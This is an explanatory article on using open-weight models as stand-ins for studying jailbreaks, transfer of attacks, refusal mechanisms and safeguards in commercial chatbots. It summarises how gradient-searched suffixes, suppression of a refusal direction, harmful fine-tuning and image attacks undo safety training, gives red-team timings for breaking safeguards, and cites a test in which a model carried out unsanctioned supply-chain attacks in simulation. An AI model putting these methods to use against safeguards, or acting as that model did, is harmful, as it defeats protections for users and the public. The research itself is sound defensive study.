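# Open-weight AI models as a research resource for studying vulnerabilities shared by commercial systems

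## Open-weight and closed models, and what each lets researchers do

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download. The best-known commercial chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's website or API (an interface that lets programs send requests to the model and receive its outputs). Researchers who want to know why a closed model fails often study the internals of an open-weight model instead, then ask whether their findings also apply to the closed one. An open-weight model used this way is called a surrogate.

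Most of the work concerns jailbreaks, memorised training data and model extraction. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. An attack developed on one model sometimes succeeds against another, which researchers call transfer. A model has memorised a training text when its weights encode that specific text. Someone may then get the model to reproduce the text, including private or copyrighted passages, which is called training-data extraction. Model extraction means learning a closed model's parameters, or copying its behaviour, by querying it. The copying is usually done by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

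### How a chatbot is made and served

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, the weights or parameters. Given some text, the function computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. These scores are the logits, and a formula known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

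p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three candidates, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds.

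Pretraining gives the weights most of their content. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program computes −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce this number, which makes that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. It has also memorised some passages, because the objective rewards predicting the exact words of the training text, and storing a passage that appears often is one way to do that.

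A model fresh from pretraining only continues text, and it will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. To turn it into an assistant, the developer trains it on example conversations, then typically has people or other models rate its answers and adjusts the weights to favour the kind of answer that scores well. The tendency to refuse comes mainly from this later training. It is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate list of forbidden topics, and further training can weaken it.

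The company runs the model on its own machines and surrounds it with system-level safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring for abuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers are adopting defence-in-depth, which combines safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. When a commercial chatbot declines a request, an outsider therefore often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. A downloaded model on a researcher's own computer runs without this surrounding software unless the researcher adds some. This makes the model's own behaviour much easier to isolate, but it also makes the set-up less like the commercial product.

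### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reserves the term "open source" for models with public weights and code, sufficiently documented training data and a permissive licence. Many models that people call open source do not meet this definition, because their developers release the weights and enough code to run them but not the training code or training data.

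A fully open model is an open-weight model whose training data and training code are also public. The usual examples are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Such models are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes an exception from outside commercial competition, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

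| What a researcher can do | Closed model, through an API | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the logits | At most a few per token, where the API offers them | Yes | Yes |
| Read internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model | Only through the developer's service, if there is one | Yes | Yes |
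| Search the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment on the same model | Only while the developer keeps that version running | Yes | Yes |

A researcher with black-box access to a model sees its inputs and outputs and little else. White-box access also lets the researcher inspect the model's parameters and internal activity.

Internal activity is the set of intermediate numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, between input and logits. Researchers who can see these numbers can look for where in the network a behaviour arises, then test their answer by changing that part. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment that could not have been run through an API. A team in Singapore examined the layers of two open-weight models, Llama-2 and Mistral, and identified several that mattered most for safe behaviour. After the team edited those layers, the models resisted jailbreaks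 while still performing well on harmless requests.

A gradient measures how much a small change in each number in a calculation would raise or lower the result. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A researcher can instead keep the weights fixed and compute gradients for the input, which show what changes to the input would push the model towards a particular output. Without gradients, finding inputs that make a model fail is largely trial and error. In one white-box study that Miller and colleagues describe, researchers made images that steered the output of a model that can interpret pictures, with a success rate above 80%. Some of the images overrode the model's safety training, and others made it state falsehoods.

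Searchable training data matters most for studying memorisation. If a model produces a paragraph that looks like someone's private email, researchers must search the training set to settle whether the model copied it or made up something plausible. If the training data is secret, an open-weight model is only slightly better than a closed one for answering this question, because white-box access helps with indirect tests.

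The problem in the last row of the table is serious in practice. Developers retire old versions of closed models, after which nobody can replicate findings about them, whereas a downloaded file of weights does not change. Sometimes researchers don't even know which version they are testing. One team tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could help professional mathematicians at a time when GPT-4 had no API. The team had to use the website, where, according to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI gave no official information about which version was answering. The team also could not set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.

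### What researchers have used the weights for

Until recently, the common claim that open models help research had little beyond anecdote to support it. For the CSET study, Miller and colleagues looked for evidence in research papers. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama-3 (April 2024), searched a large corpus of scholarly work for papers that mentioned a family in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each. Of roughly 550 papers, 258 needed access to the weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. Using a similar process for closed models, they reviewed about 200 papers and found 137 that used one, or 135 without duplicates.

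They sorted what the researchers had done into eight kinds of use:

| Kind of use | What it involves | Needs weights? | Share of the open-model papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or domain with further training | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Analysing parameters, internal activity or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | Yes | 27% |
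| Modification | Other changes, for efficiency, performance or behaviour | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Extending general knowledge with large amounts of new text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining a text model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Running models on different chips and devices | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Any probing through inputs and outputs | No | Not counted |

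The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

Research on closed models was far less varied. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted the model, and none fine-tuned it. Because OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service, Miller and colleagues also searched for papers that had used it and found eight, which make up the rest of the 137. As of June 2025, that service let customers upload at most 512 megabytes of training data by default, choose among three training methods, set a few options and watch a few summary statistics. Customers could not see what was changing inside the model. OpenAI had also halved the upload limit from one gigabyte during the CSET study, and research groups that had planned around the old limit would have had to start again or ask for an exemption.

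Limited access can still be enough for an important result. In an experiment described in the CSET study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2 themselves. A small number of training examples designed to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals did so, and a large set of ordinary, harmless examples weakened them unintentionally. The researchers needed only to compare behaviour before and after fine-tuning. To find out what had changed in the weights, they would have had to use Llama-2.

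The comparison of 258 with 137 doesn't show which kind of model researchers prefer, because Miller and colleagues deliberately excluded papers that only prompted an open model, and they reviewed fewer closed-model papers. The finding that five of the eight uses strictly require weights is also partly a matter of definition. Hardware benchmarking, for example, was almost certain to require them because no API lets a customer choose the chip. The more informative results are that researchers do all eight in well-cited work, and that those with only an API hardly ever did more than prompt the model.

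The sample has other limitations, most of which the study acknowledges. A paper that used Llama-2 without naming it in the title or abstract would not appear. Citation counts are a rough proxy for importance. American models are over-represented, even though the study relaxed its criteria to include two Chinese families. Because the study selected models for popularity and performance, it left out fully open models. None of the eight families has public pretraining data, so the study provides almost no information about memorisation research that depends on searching a training set.

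The difference in access between open-weight and closed models is also partly a commercial choice. Developers of closed models could expose more of their models' internals through their APIs, or give vetted researchers structured access (controlled access deeper than the public gets). Miller and colleagues say developers are reluctant to do this because of concerns over intellectual property, competitiveness and revenue.

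### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A surrogate is more convincing if it is roughly as capable as the system it stands in for. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

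The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. An average is steadier, and the research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag at four months for the period from January 2026. Both measurements compare public releases. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka points out, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

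The lag also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its previous internal evaluations. The lag also depends on the test. An undated forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, gives a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public data and eight to ten on those with private data. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune more heavily to the public tests, or because the questions have leaked into their training data. In either case, the private figure is the better guide.

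These numbers describe the best open-weight model on a given date, but researchers often work with much smaller and older models. Most of the models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Miller and colleagues note that models of this size can run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster, which is much of their appeal to university groups. A laboratory still using the original Llama-3 in December 2026 is working with a model more than two and a half years old.

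## When a finding about an open model applies to a commercial one

To apply a finding from an open-weight model to a commercial system, researchers need evidence of a shared vulnerability, a weakness that both systems have for the same underlying reason. Similar capability is little evidence of this by itself, because two models can have the same benchmark scores and still fail for different reasons. When the reason is shared, researchers who know why the open model fails can predict when the commercial system should fail too, and a repair that works on one has a fair chance of working on the other. Researchers can't draw either conclusion just because the two systems fail in the same way.

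### What looks like a shared vulnerability but isn't

The most common mistake is to assume that two models that fail in the same way fail for the same reason. Suppose two chatbots both give instructions they should have withheld. One may have failed because an unusual phrasing got past its refusal training, and the other because its developer never trained it to refuse that kind of request. Real systems do have gaps of the second kind. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), safeguards can be uneven even within a single category of misuse, and testers got direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

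Sometimes a jailbreak only appears to transfer between models because of a measurement error. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a fixed set of published jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models, using another model to judge the answers. They warn that weaker judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. Studies that rely on such judges overestimate transfer.

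A flaw can also pass from one model to another through distillation. Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair, the student, on the other's answers to harmless requests. The student's internal activity came to resemble the teacher's, and jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher. An open model trained this way could be a good surrogate for its teacher. But a flaw found in both may show only that distillation passed it on, and it gives no reason to expect the same flaw in a third model with a different lineage.

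Other flaws exist only because users run the model themselves. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study of what a malicious user might do with the weights. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and the result still fell short of its closed model o3. The finding helps in deciding whether to release weights, but it has little bearing on ChatGPT, whose users have no weights to retrain. Commercial models sold with a fine-tuning service are a borderline case, because customers can do some of this retraining, as the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed.

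### The inference in four premises

The argument from a surrogate to a commercial system has four premises:

1. The open model and the closed model are built alike.
2. The flaw comes from something they have in common.
3. Nothing around the hosted model removes the flaw.
4. A limited test on the commercial system can confirm it.

A flaw found in an open model probably exists in a commercial one if the two are built alike and the flaw comes from what they share. Customers never use the commercial model on its own, so whether the product is vulnerable also depends on the software and staff around the model. Any conclusion about the commercial system is a prediction until someone tests that system.

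### Whether the models are built alike

It is fairly safe to assume that open and commercial models share a general design. Angell and colleagues describe leading language models as very large transformers, the standard type of neural network for text, and developers train them in broadly the same stages. But outsiders usually can't check anything more specific, such as the details of a closed model's safety training.

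The best available measure of resemblance shows the difficulty. Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless requests through each open model and recorded its internal activity. For every request, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Each model thus produced a set of links between requests, G, and the similarity of two models is the overlap between their sets:

similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

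If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every request, their similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. Among the pairs tested, no two highly similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. But the calculation requires access to both models' internal activity, so nobody outside the company can do it for a closed model.

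The usual reply is that models can end up similar even when developers train them differently. Angell and colleagues cite the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data for different purposes converge on similar internal representations. They also found that similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which may be encouraging for people studying large commercial models. However, only six of the 20 models were that big, three of those six were successive versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the sample included no closed models.

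It seems reasonable to assume that open and commercial models have similar flaws when those flaws arise from the basic design or from pretraining on web text. The assumption is much weaker for flaws in refusal training, because companies put very different amounts of effort into safeguards.

### Whether the flaw comes from what they have in common

Even very similar models differ in some ways, and a flaw found in one may come from one of those differences. Evidence on how well jailbreaks transfer between models gives this objection some support. Angell and colleagues call transfer highly inconsistent and unpredictable, especially against models with heavy safety training. Jailbreaks would probably transfer more consistently if most of them exploited something common to all large language models.

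A jailbreak's success within one family of models is also weak evidence of a general cause. One that works on six sizes of Qwen may exploit something peculiar to Qwen, because developers often distil the small models in a family from a larger one or train them all on the same data. Angell and colleagues suggest this is why further distillation within a family hardly changed the models' similarity.

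Their distillation across families is the best reply, because it changed the similarity of two models instead of just observing it. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreak transfer also rose, even though the student saw only the teacher's answers to harmless requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text in general, and that gaps in safety training are only part of the explanation.

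This is good evidence, though it comes from only three pairs. The rise in transfer didn't closely track the rise in similarity, which may be because the researchers measured similarity at one layer while transfer depends on the whole model. Distillation could also have changed something else that affects transfer. To make a stronger case for a common cause, researchers would first use white-box access to identify the part of an open model that produces the flaw and show that changing this part removes it. They would then look for the same mechanism in models from unrelated developers.

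### What filters and monitoring change

A commercial product has system-level safeguards outside the model's weights, and a surrogate normally lacks them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI lists filters, as well as monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Some companies also pay people to report ways around the safeguards.

With an output filter, the model may still have the flaw and write the harmful answer, but the customer never sees it. Account monitoring does little against an attack that works the first time, but a lot against one that needs many attempts. In a public contest in November 2026, described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, contestants broke the most resistant of 24 models on 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant on 11.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.3% chance each time would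 have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, but only about 6% in 20. A company that closes suspicious accounts quickly can therefore make a real flaw hard to exploit.

The developer of a hosted system can also change it quickly, by adding a filter or retraining the model after learning of an attack. A flaw demonstrated in an open model may have existed in a commercial one last month but since disappeared.

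The strongest objection to applying surrogate findings to products is that the best commercial safeguards work well enough to make the model's own flaws mostly irrelevant. The most direct evidence on this comes from the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) presented the team's figures, and the institute published them in full later in December 2025. The team measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests to the same model, and it broke every system it tested.

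| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| Two recent systems from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

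The claim that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break comes from the last row, which compares one open-weight model with a closed system that its developer had defended well. The less protected of the two systems from different companies took 30 minutes to break, only ten minutes more than the open-weight model. The AI Security Institute notes that attack times for open-weight models are similar to those for less well-defended companies or categories of request.

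The gap between biological and other requests was even larger, and it occurred within a single model. The institute explains that a company may add a monitoring model designed to catch only one category of misuse, leaving others much more accessible. A finding about biological misuse from an open surrogate model may therefore not apply to a commercial product, even while the same weakness remains easy to exploit there for other purposes.

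The institute also compared resistance with general capability, using data from a public contest in attacking AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) and scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. In a linear fit, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large improvements to investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

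This result means that an open model may match a commercial system in capability but be far less resistant, so the short lag between open and closed models is weaker evidence than it seems that one can stand in for the other. But greater capability alone hasn't eliminated the newer models' vulnerabilities, so researchers shouldn't dismiss a flaw found in a weaker surrogate just because the commercial model is more capable.

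Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric", and the hours needed depend on who is attacking and what they already know. The institute's results are also hard to check because it doesn't name the systems. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) had already complained about this in *HELM Safety*, after the institute published an evaluation of five unnamed models.

Newer tests show the same unevenness. In spring 2026, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated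 technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which suggests that hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure.

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four closed systems and calculated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives costs of about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. All four systems are closed, so secret weights can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold.

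How much system-level safeguards weaken the inference from an open model to a commercial one depends on the quality of those safeguards, and in a poorly defended product they may hardly matter. When a product is well defended, a flaw in the open model is a reason to investigate, but a claim that customers can exploit it needs separate evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers in late 2025 at around half when they had ten attempts, so even good protection was far from complete.

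Safeguards can also have flaws, which researchers can't find by testing a surrogate that lacks those safeguards. The institute points out that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its monitoring model is weaker than the model it monitors. Angell and colleagues nonetheless recommend external classifiers, because developers can inspect and upgrade them separately from the model. If companies follow this advice, more of a product's security will depend on parts that researchers can't study in an open model.

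Published comparisons often do not separate the model from the system it runs in. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). This is a sensible way to simulate what a motivated attacker would face, but it cannot show whether a closed model's better score comes from its weights or from the filters around them.

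### What a limited test can confirm

A researcher who understands a flaw in an open model doesn't have to search a commercial system from scratch. A small test of the predicted failure may be enough, and one clear instance shows that the system can fail in this way.

A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. FAR.AI says its results for the two systems that withstood its attacks are "not a certificate of safety". It tried only a representative set of attacks, and its headline costs assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. A model can also answer the same request differently each time. If a flaw appears in one answer in ten, a test that takes one answer will miss it 90% of the time, and a test that takes ten will still miss it about 35% of the time. Angell and colleagues took ten answers to every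 input and recorded both the average score, which shows how reliably a jailbreak works, and the highest, which shows whether it worked at all.

The system may also change before anyone can use the result. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, and The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. A result on a commercial product therefore needs a date and, if possible, a version.

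The same failure in an open model and a commercial one may have different causes. Outside researchers can best address this by testing the explanation as well as the failure. If the explanation developed on the open model predicts which kinds of request will trigger the failure and which won't, and the commercial system shows the same pattern, coincidence becomes less plausible.

Evaluators who have the developer's cooperation can test a closed model more directly by switching off its safeguards. For the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers turned off the classifiers designed to block unauthorised cyber activity to see what the model itself would attempt. The institute also disabled the cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and warns that the results don't reflect performance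 in public deployment. Such tests can establish that a closed model has a flaw, but another test with the safeguards on is needed to show whether customers can reach it.

### An invented example: one finding, then ten

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain closed model has a particular flaw. A given open model shows the flaw 80% of the time if the closed model has it, and 40% of the time if the closed model doesn't. The researcher tests one open model and finds the flaw. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

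P(flaw in closed model | flaw in open model) = (0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the closed model has the flaw in 30, and the open model shows it in 24 of those. The open model also shows the flaw in 28 of the 70 cases where the closed model doesn't have it. Finding the flaw in the open model therefore raises the probability that the closed model has it from 30% to about 46% (24 of 52), which is still less than half. If the open model doesn't have the flaw, the probability falls to 12.5% (6 of 48).

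The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 80% to 40%, so each positive finding doubles the odds that the closed model has the flaw, as long as the findings are independent once we know whether it does. Starting from odds of 3 to 7, ten such findings would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, giving a probability of about 99.8%.

Now suppose the ten open models are all fine-tuned versions of one base model, and fine-tuning does not affect the flaw. The first test shows whether the base model has the flaw. The other nine give the same result, so the probability stays at 46%.

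The other nine descendants add little even when inheritance is imperfect. Suppose each descendant shows the flaw 95% of the time if the base model has it and 5% of the time if not. One positive finding then puts the probability that the closed model has the flaw at about 45%. Some doubt remains about the base model, because a descendant can show a flaw that its base lacks. Ten positive findings remove nearly all of that doubt but raise the probability only to 46%. A thousand could not raise it further, because the descendants provide evidence about the closed model only through their common ancestor.

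Three positive findings from unrelated lineages would raise the probability much more, to 77%. In practice, lineages are rarely unrelated, because developers train on much of the same web text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models. The 20 models that Angell and colleagues studied belong to three families, so as evidence about an unseen closed model they probably count as much closer to three observations than to twenty.

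Testing the commercial system directly can be more informative than testing another open model. Suppose the probability that the closed model has the flaw is again 46%. The test detects the flaw only half the time when it is present, because filters may hide it, and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. A positive result raises the probability to about 90%, while a negative one lowers it to 31%, almost the same as the researcher's original estimate.

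## Jailbreaks: what open models explained and when attacks carry over

Until 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to generate them automatically had little success against chatbots. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the work with gradients, which require a model's weights to compute. The gradients guided a search for text that, when added to a harmful request, made the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing. Much of this text was close to gibberish, so people would probably not have found it by hand.

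When the researchers ran a separate search for each request, the method got Vicuna, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, to attempt 99 of 100 harmful requests. They also searched for a single text that would work on many requests. A text found by searching over 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna. When they repeated the search with Llama-2, Meta's open-weight model, the resulting text worked on 84 of the 100.

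The bigger surprise was transfer. The researchers took texts they had found on Vicuna and a similar open-weight model, Guanaco, and tried them on closed models with 388 harmful requests:

| Closed model | Request alone | Best single short text | Any of several texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
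| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

In the last column, a request counts as a success if at least one of the texts worked. The paper's introduction gives a rate of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the two models' rates differ greatly. The figure for PaLM-2, a Google model, isn't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers checked eight of its answers each time and counted a success if any of them was harmful. Claude 2's low figure may be partly due to a filter on Anthropic's website, which seems to have stopped some requests before they reached the model.

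Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They published the method because it was simple and resembled earlier work, so any dedicated team would eventually have found it. Angell (2026) said in a February talk that such attacks don't work so well on most current models.

Zou and colleagues suggested two reasons why the texts transferred. The first was that Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which made it roughly a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image recognition had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy, so this would explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable. But the texts also had some success against Google's and Anthropic's models, whose design and training probably differed much more from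 Vicuna's. The second suggestion was therefore that attacks may transfer to some extent between any language models that learn from similar text.

Some of what the search found was certainly specific to the open models. The texts fitted Vicuna and Guanaco better as the search continued, but after a point they became less effective against the closed models. Zou and colleagues suggested testing whether distilling Claude or GPT-4 into open models would improve transfer.

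### What the weights revealed about refusal

White-box studies have since helped explain why a little added text can undo safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on the first few words of a reply. Most refusals open in one of a few ways, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the probabilities of those opening words. Further into the reply, the model's predictions are much closer to what they were before safety training, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. Zou and colleagues had already noticed this tendency and described a compliant opening as switching the model into "a kind of 'mode'".

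To see this, researchers needed the probabilities from a model before and after its safety training. The developers of some open-weight models publish both versions, whereas users of a commercial chatbot get only the finished one.

Another explanation comes from the model's internal activity. Researchers can treat the thousands of numbers at any layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found that harmful and harmless requests differ, on average, along one direction in this space. In several open-weight models, suppressing activity along that direction made the model answer harmful requests, and adding activity along it made the model refuse harmless ones. These results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

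The refusal direction also helps explain which attacks carry over. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 method to generate 10,000 added texts for each of four open-weight models. They measured how strongly each request alone activated the refusal direction and how much the added text reduced that activation. Texts that reduced it more transferred more often to requests they weren't made for, and requests that activated the direction only weakly on their own were easier to jailbreak. Changes in other directions mattered less, and their effect varied by model.

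Similarity of meaning between two requests had surprisingly little to do with whether a text that worked for one also worked for the other. In the models of Ball and colleagues, it accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success.

It is less clear whether every kind of jailbreak works through the same mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) gives some evidence that many do. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with one type of jailbreak and used it to make a model more resistant to quite different types. They also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weakened the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. The second finding is probably more direct evidence, because making a model more inclined to refuse in general would also make it more resistant to every type of jailbreak.

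Angell is more doubtful. The refusal direction fits attacks that add near-gibberish to the prompt, but the most successful jailbreaks in Angell's experiments asked the model to play a persona or appealed to its helpfulness. Angell suspects that these work differently.

Both explanations could plausibly apply to commercial models, because their developers also add refusal late in training, by broadly similar methods. But outsiders cannot look for a refusal direction inside a closed model, and the four models that Ball and colleagues examined were small, with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters.

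### Where transfer failed

Texts like those from 2023 don't work on every model, which suggests that refusal doesn't have the same weak point everywhere. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested such texts on 13 open-weight models. They repeated the search three times on each group of models that Zou and colleagues had used, then measured how much each text raised the percentage of requests that a model answered harmfully. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

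All three had received preference training, which uses ratings of a model's answers. Six of the 13 models had received this training for safety, and attack texts developed on other models transferred especially poorly to them. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, such as Vicuna, were much easier to break, including some that refused almost every harmful request when asked directly.

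Searching on the preference-trained models themselves did not help. Texts found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Some barely worked on the model the researchers used to find them. On the larger Llama-2, the average increase was only four percentage points.

Meade and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict the 2023 results. They reproduced some of those results, including the success against GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't deny that transferable texts exist, but they claim that most searches don't produce one and that a text from any given group of models fails on most others.

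The results disagree partly because the two groups measured success differently. Zou and colleagues reported the best result from several texts, or whether any of them worked, while Meade and colleagues averaged over repeated searches. An attacker needs only one text that works, so the best result is the right measure of danger. The average is more useful for judging whether two models share a flaw, because a single success among many attempts may depend on a quirk.

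The choice of surrogate also matters a great deal. Researchers would have expected the texts to work on Llama-2 if they had tried them only on Vicuna and its relatives, but would not have expected them to work on GPT-3.5 if they had tried only Llama-2.

Attacks that use images transfer even less. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open-weight models that take both pictures and text. They used gradients to make images that would get a model to comply with harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for, but hardly any worked on another model, even one built with the same language model or image-processing component. Images made for eight models at once worked on all eight but not on any others.

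The researchers then looked for transfer between near-copies. Four of their models had started from identical components and trained on overlapping data. An image made for one of these raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the original target. Further training removed most of the effect. An image made for a model after one pass over its training data brought the score of the three-pass version to only about 40%, up from 30% with no attack. A model with the same starting components but an additional training stage wasn't affected.

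Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer by attacking eight models that each differed from the target in only one detail of training. Outsiders don't have such closely matched models for a commercial system. The researchers say they tried hard to find transferable images and mostly failed, but they don't claim that such images are impossible.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers a reason why attacks through text and images transfer differently. A piece of text is the same input for every language model, but each model first converts an image into internal numbers in its own way. An attack through an image is therefore more like an attack on one model's internal representations, and it transfers only to models whose representations are arranged similarly. The paper describes text as entering through a shared tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens),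 but this can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2023 experiments attacks transferred between models that split text into completely different tokens. Those models had at least learned from the same languages, and often from the same websites.

### Measuring similarity across 20 models

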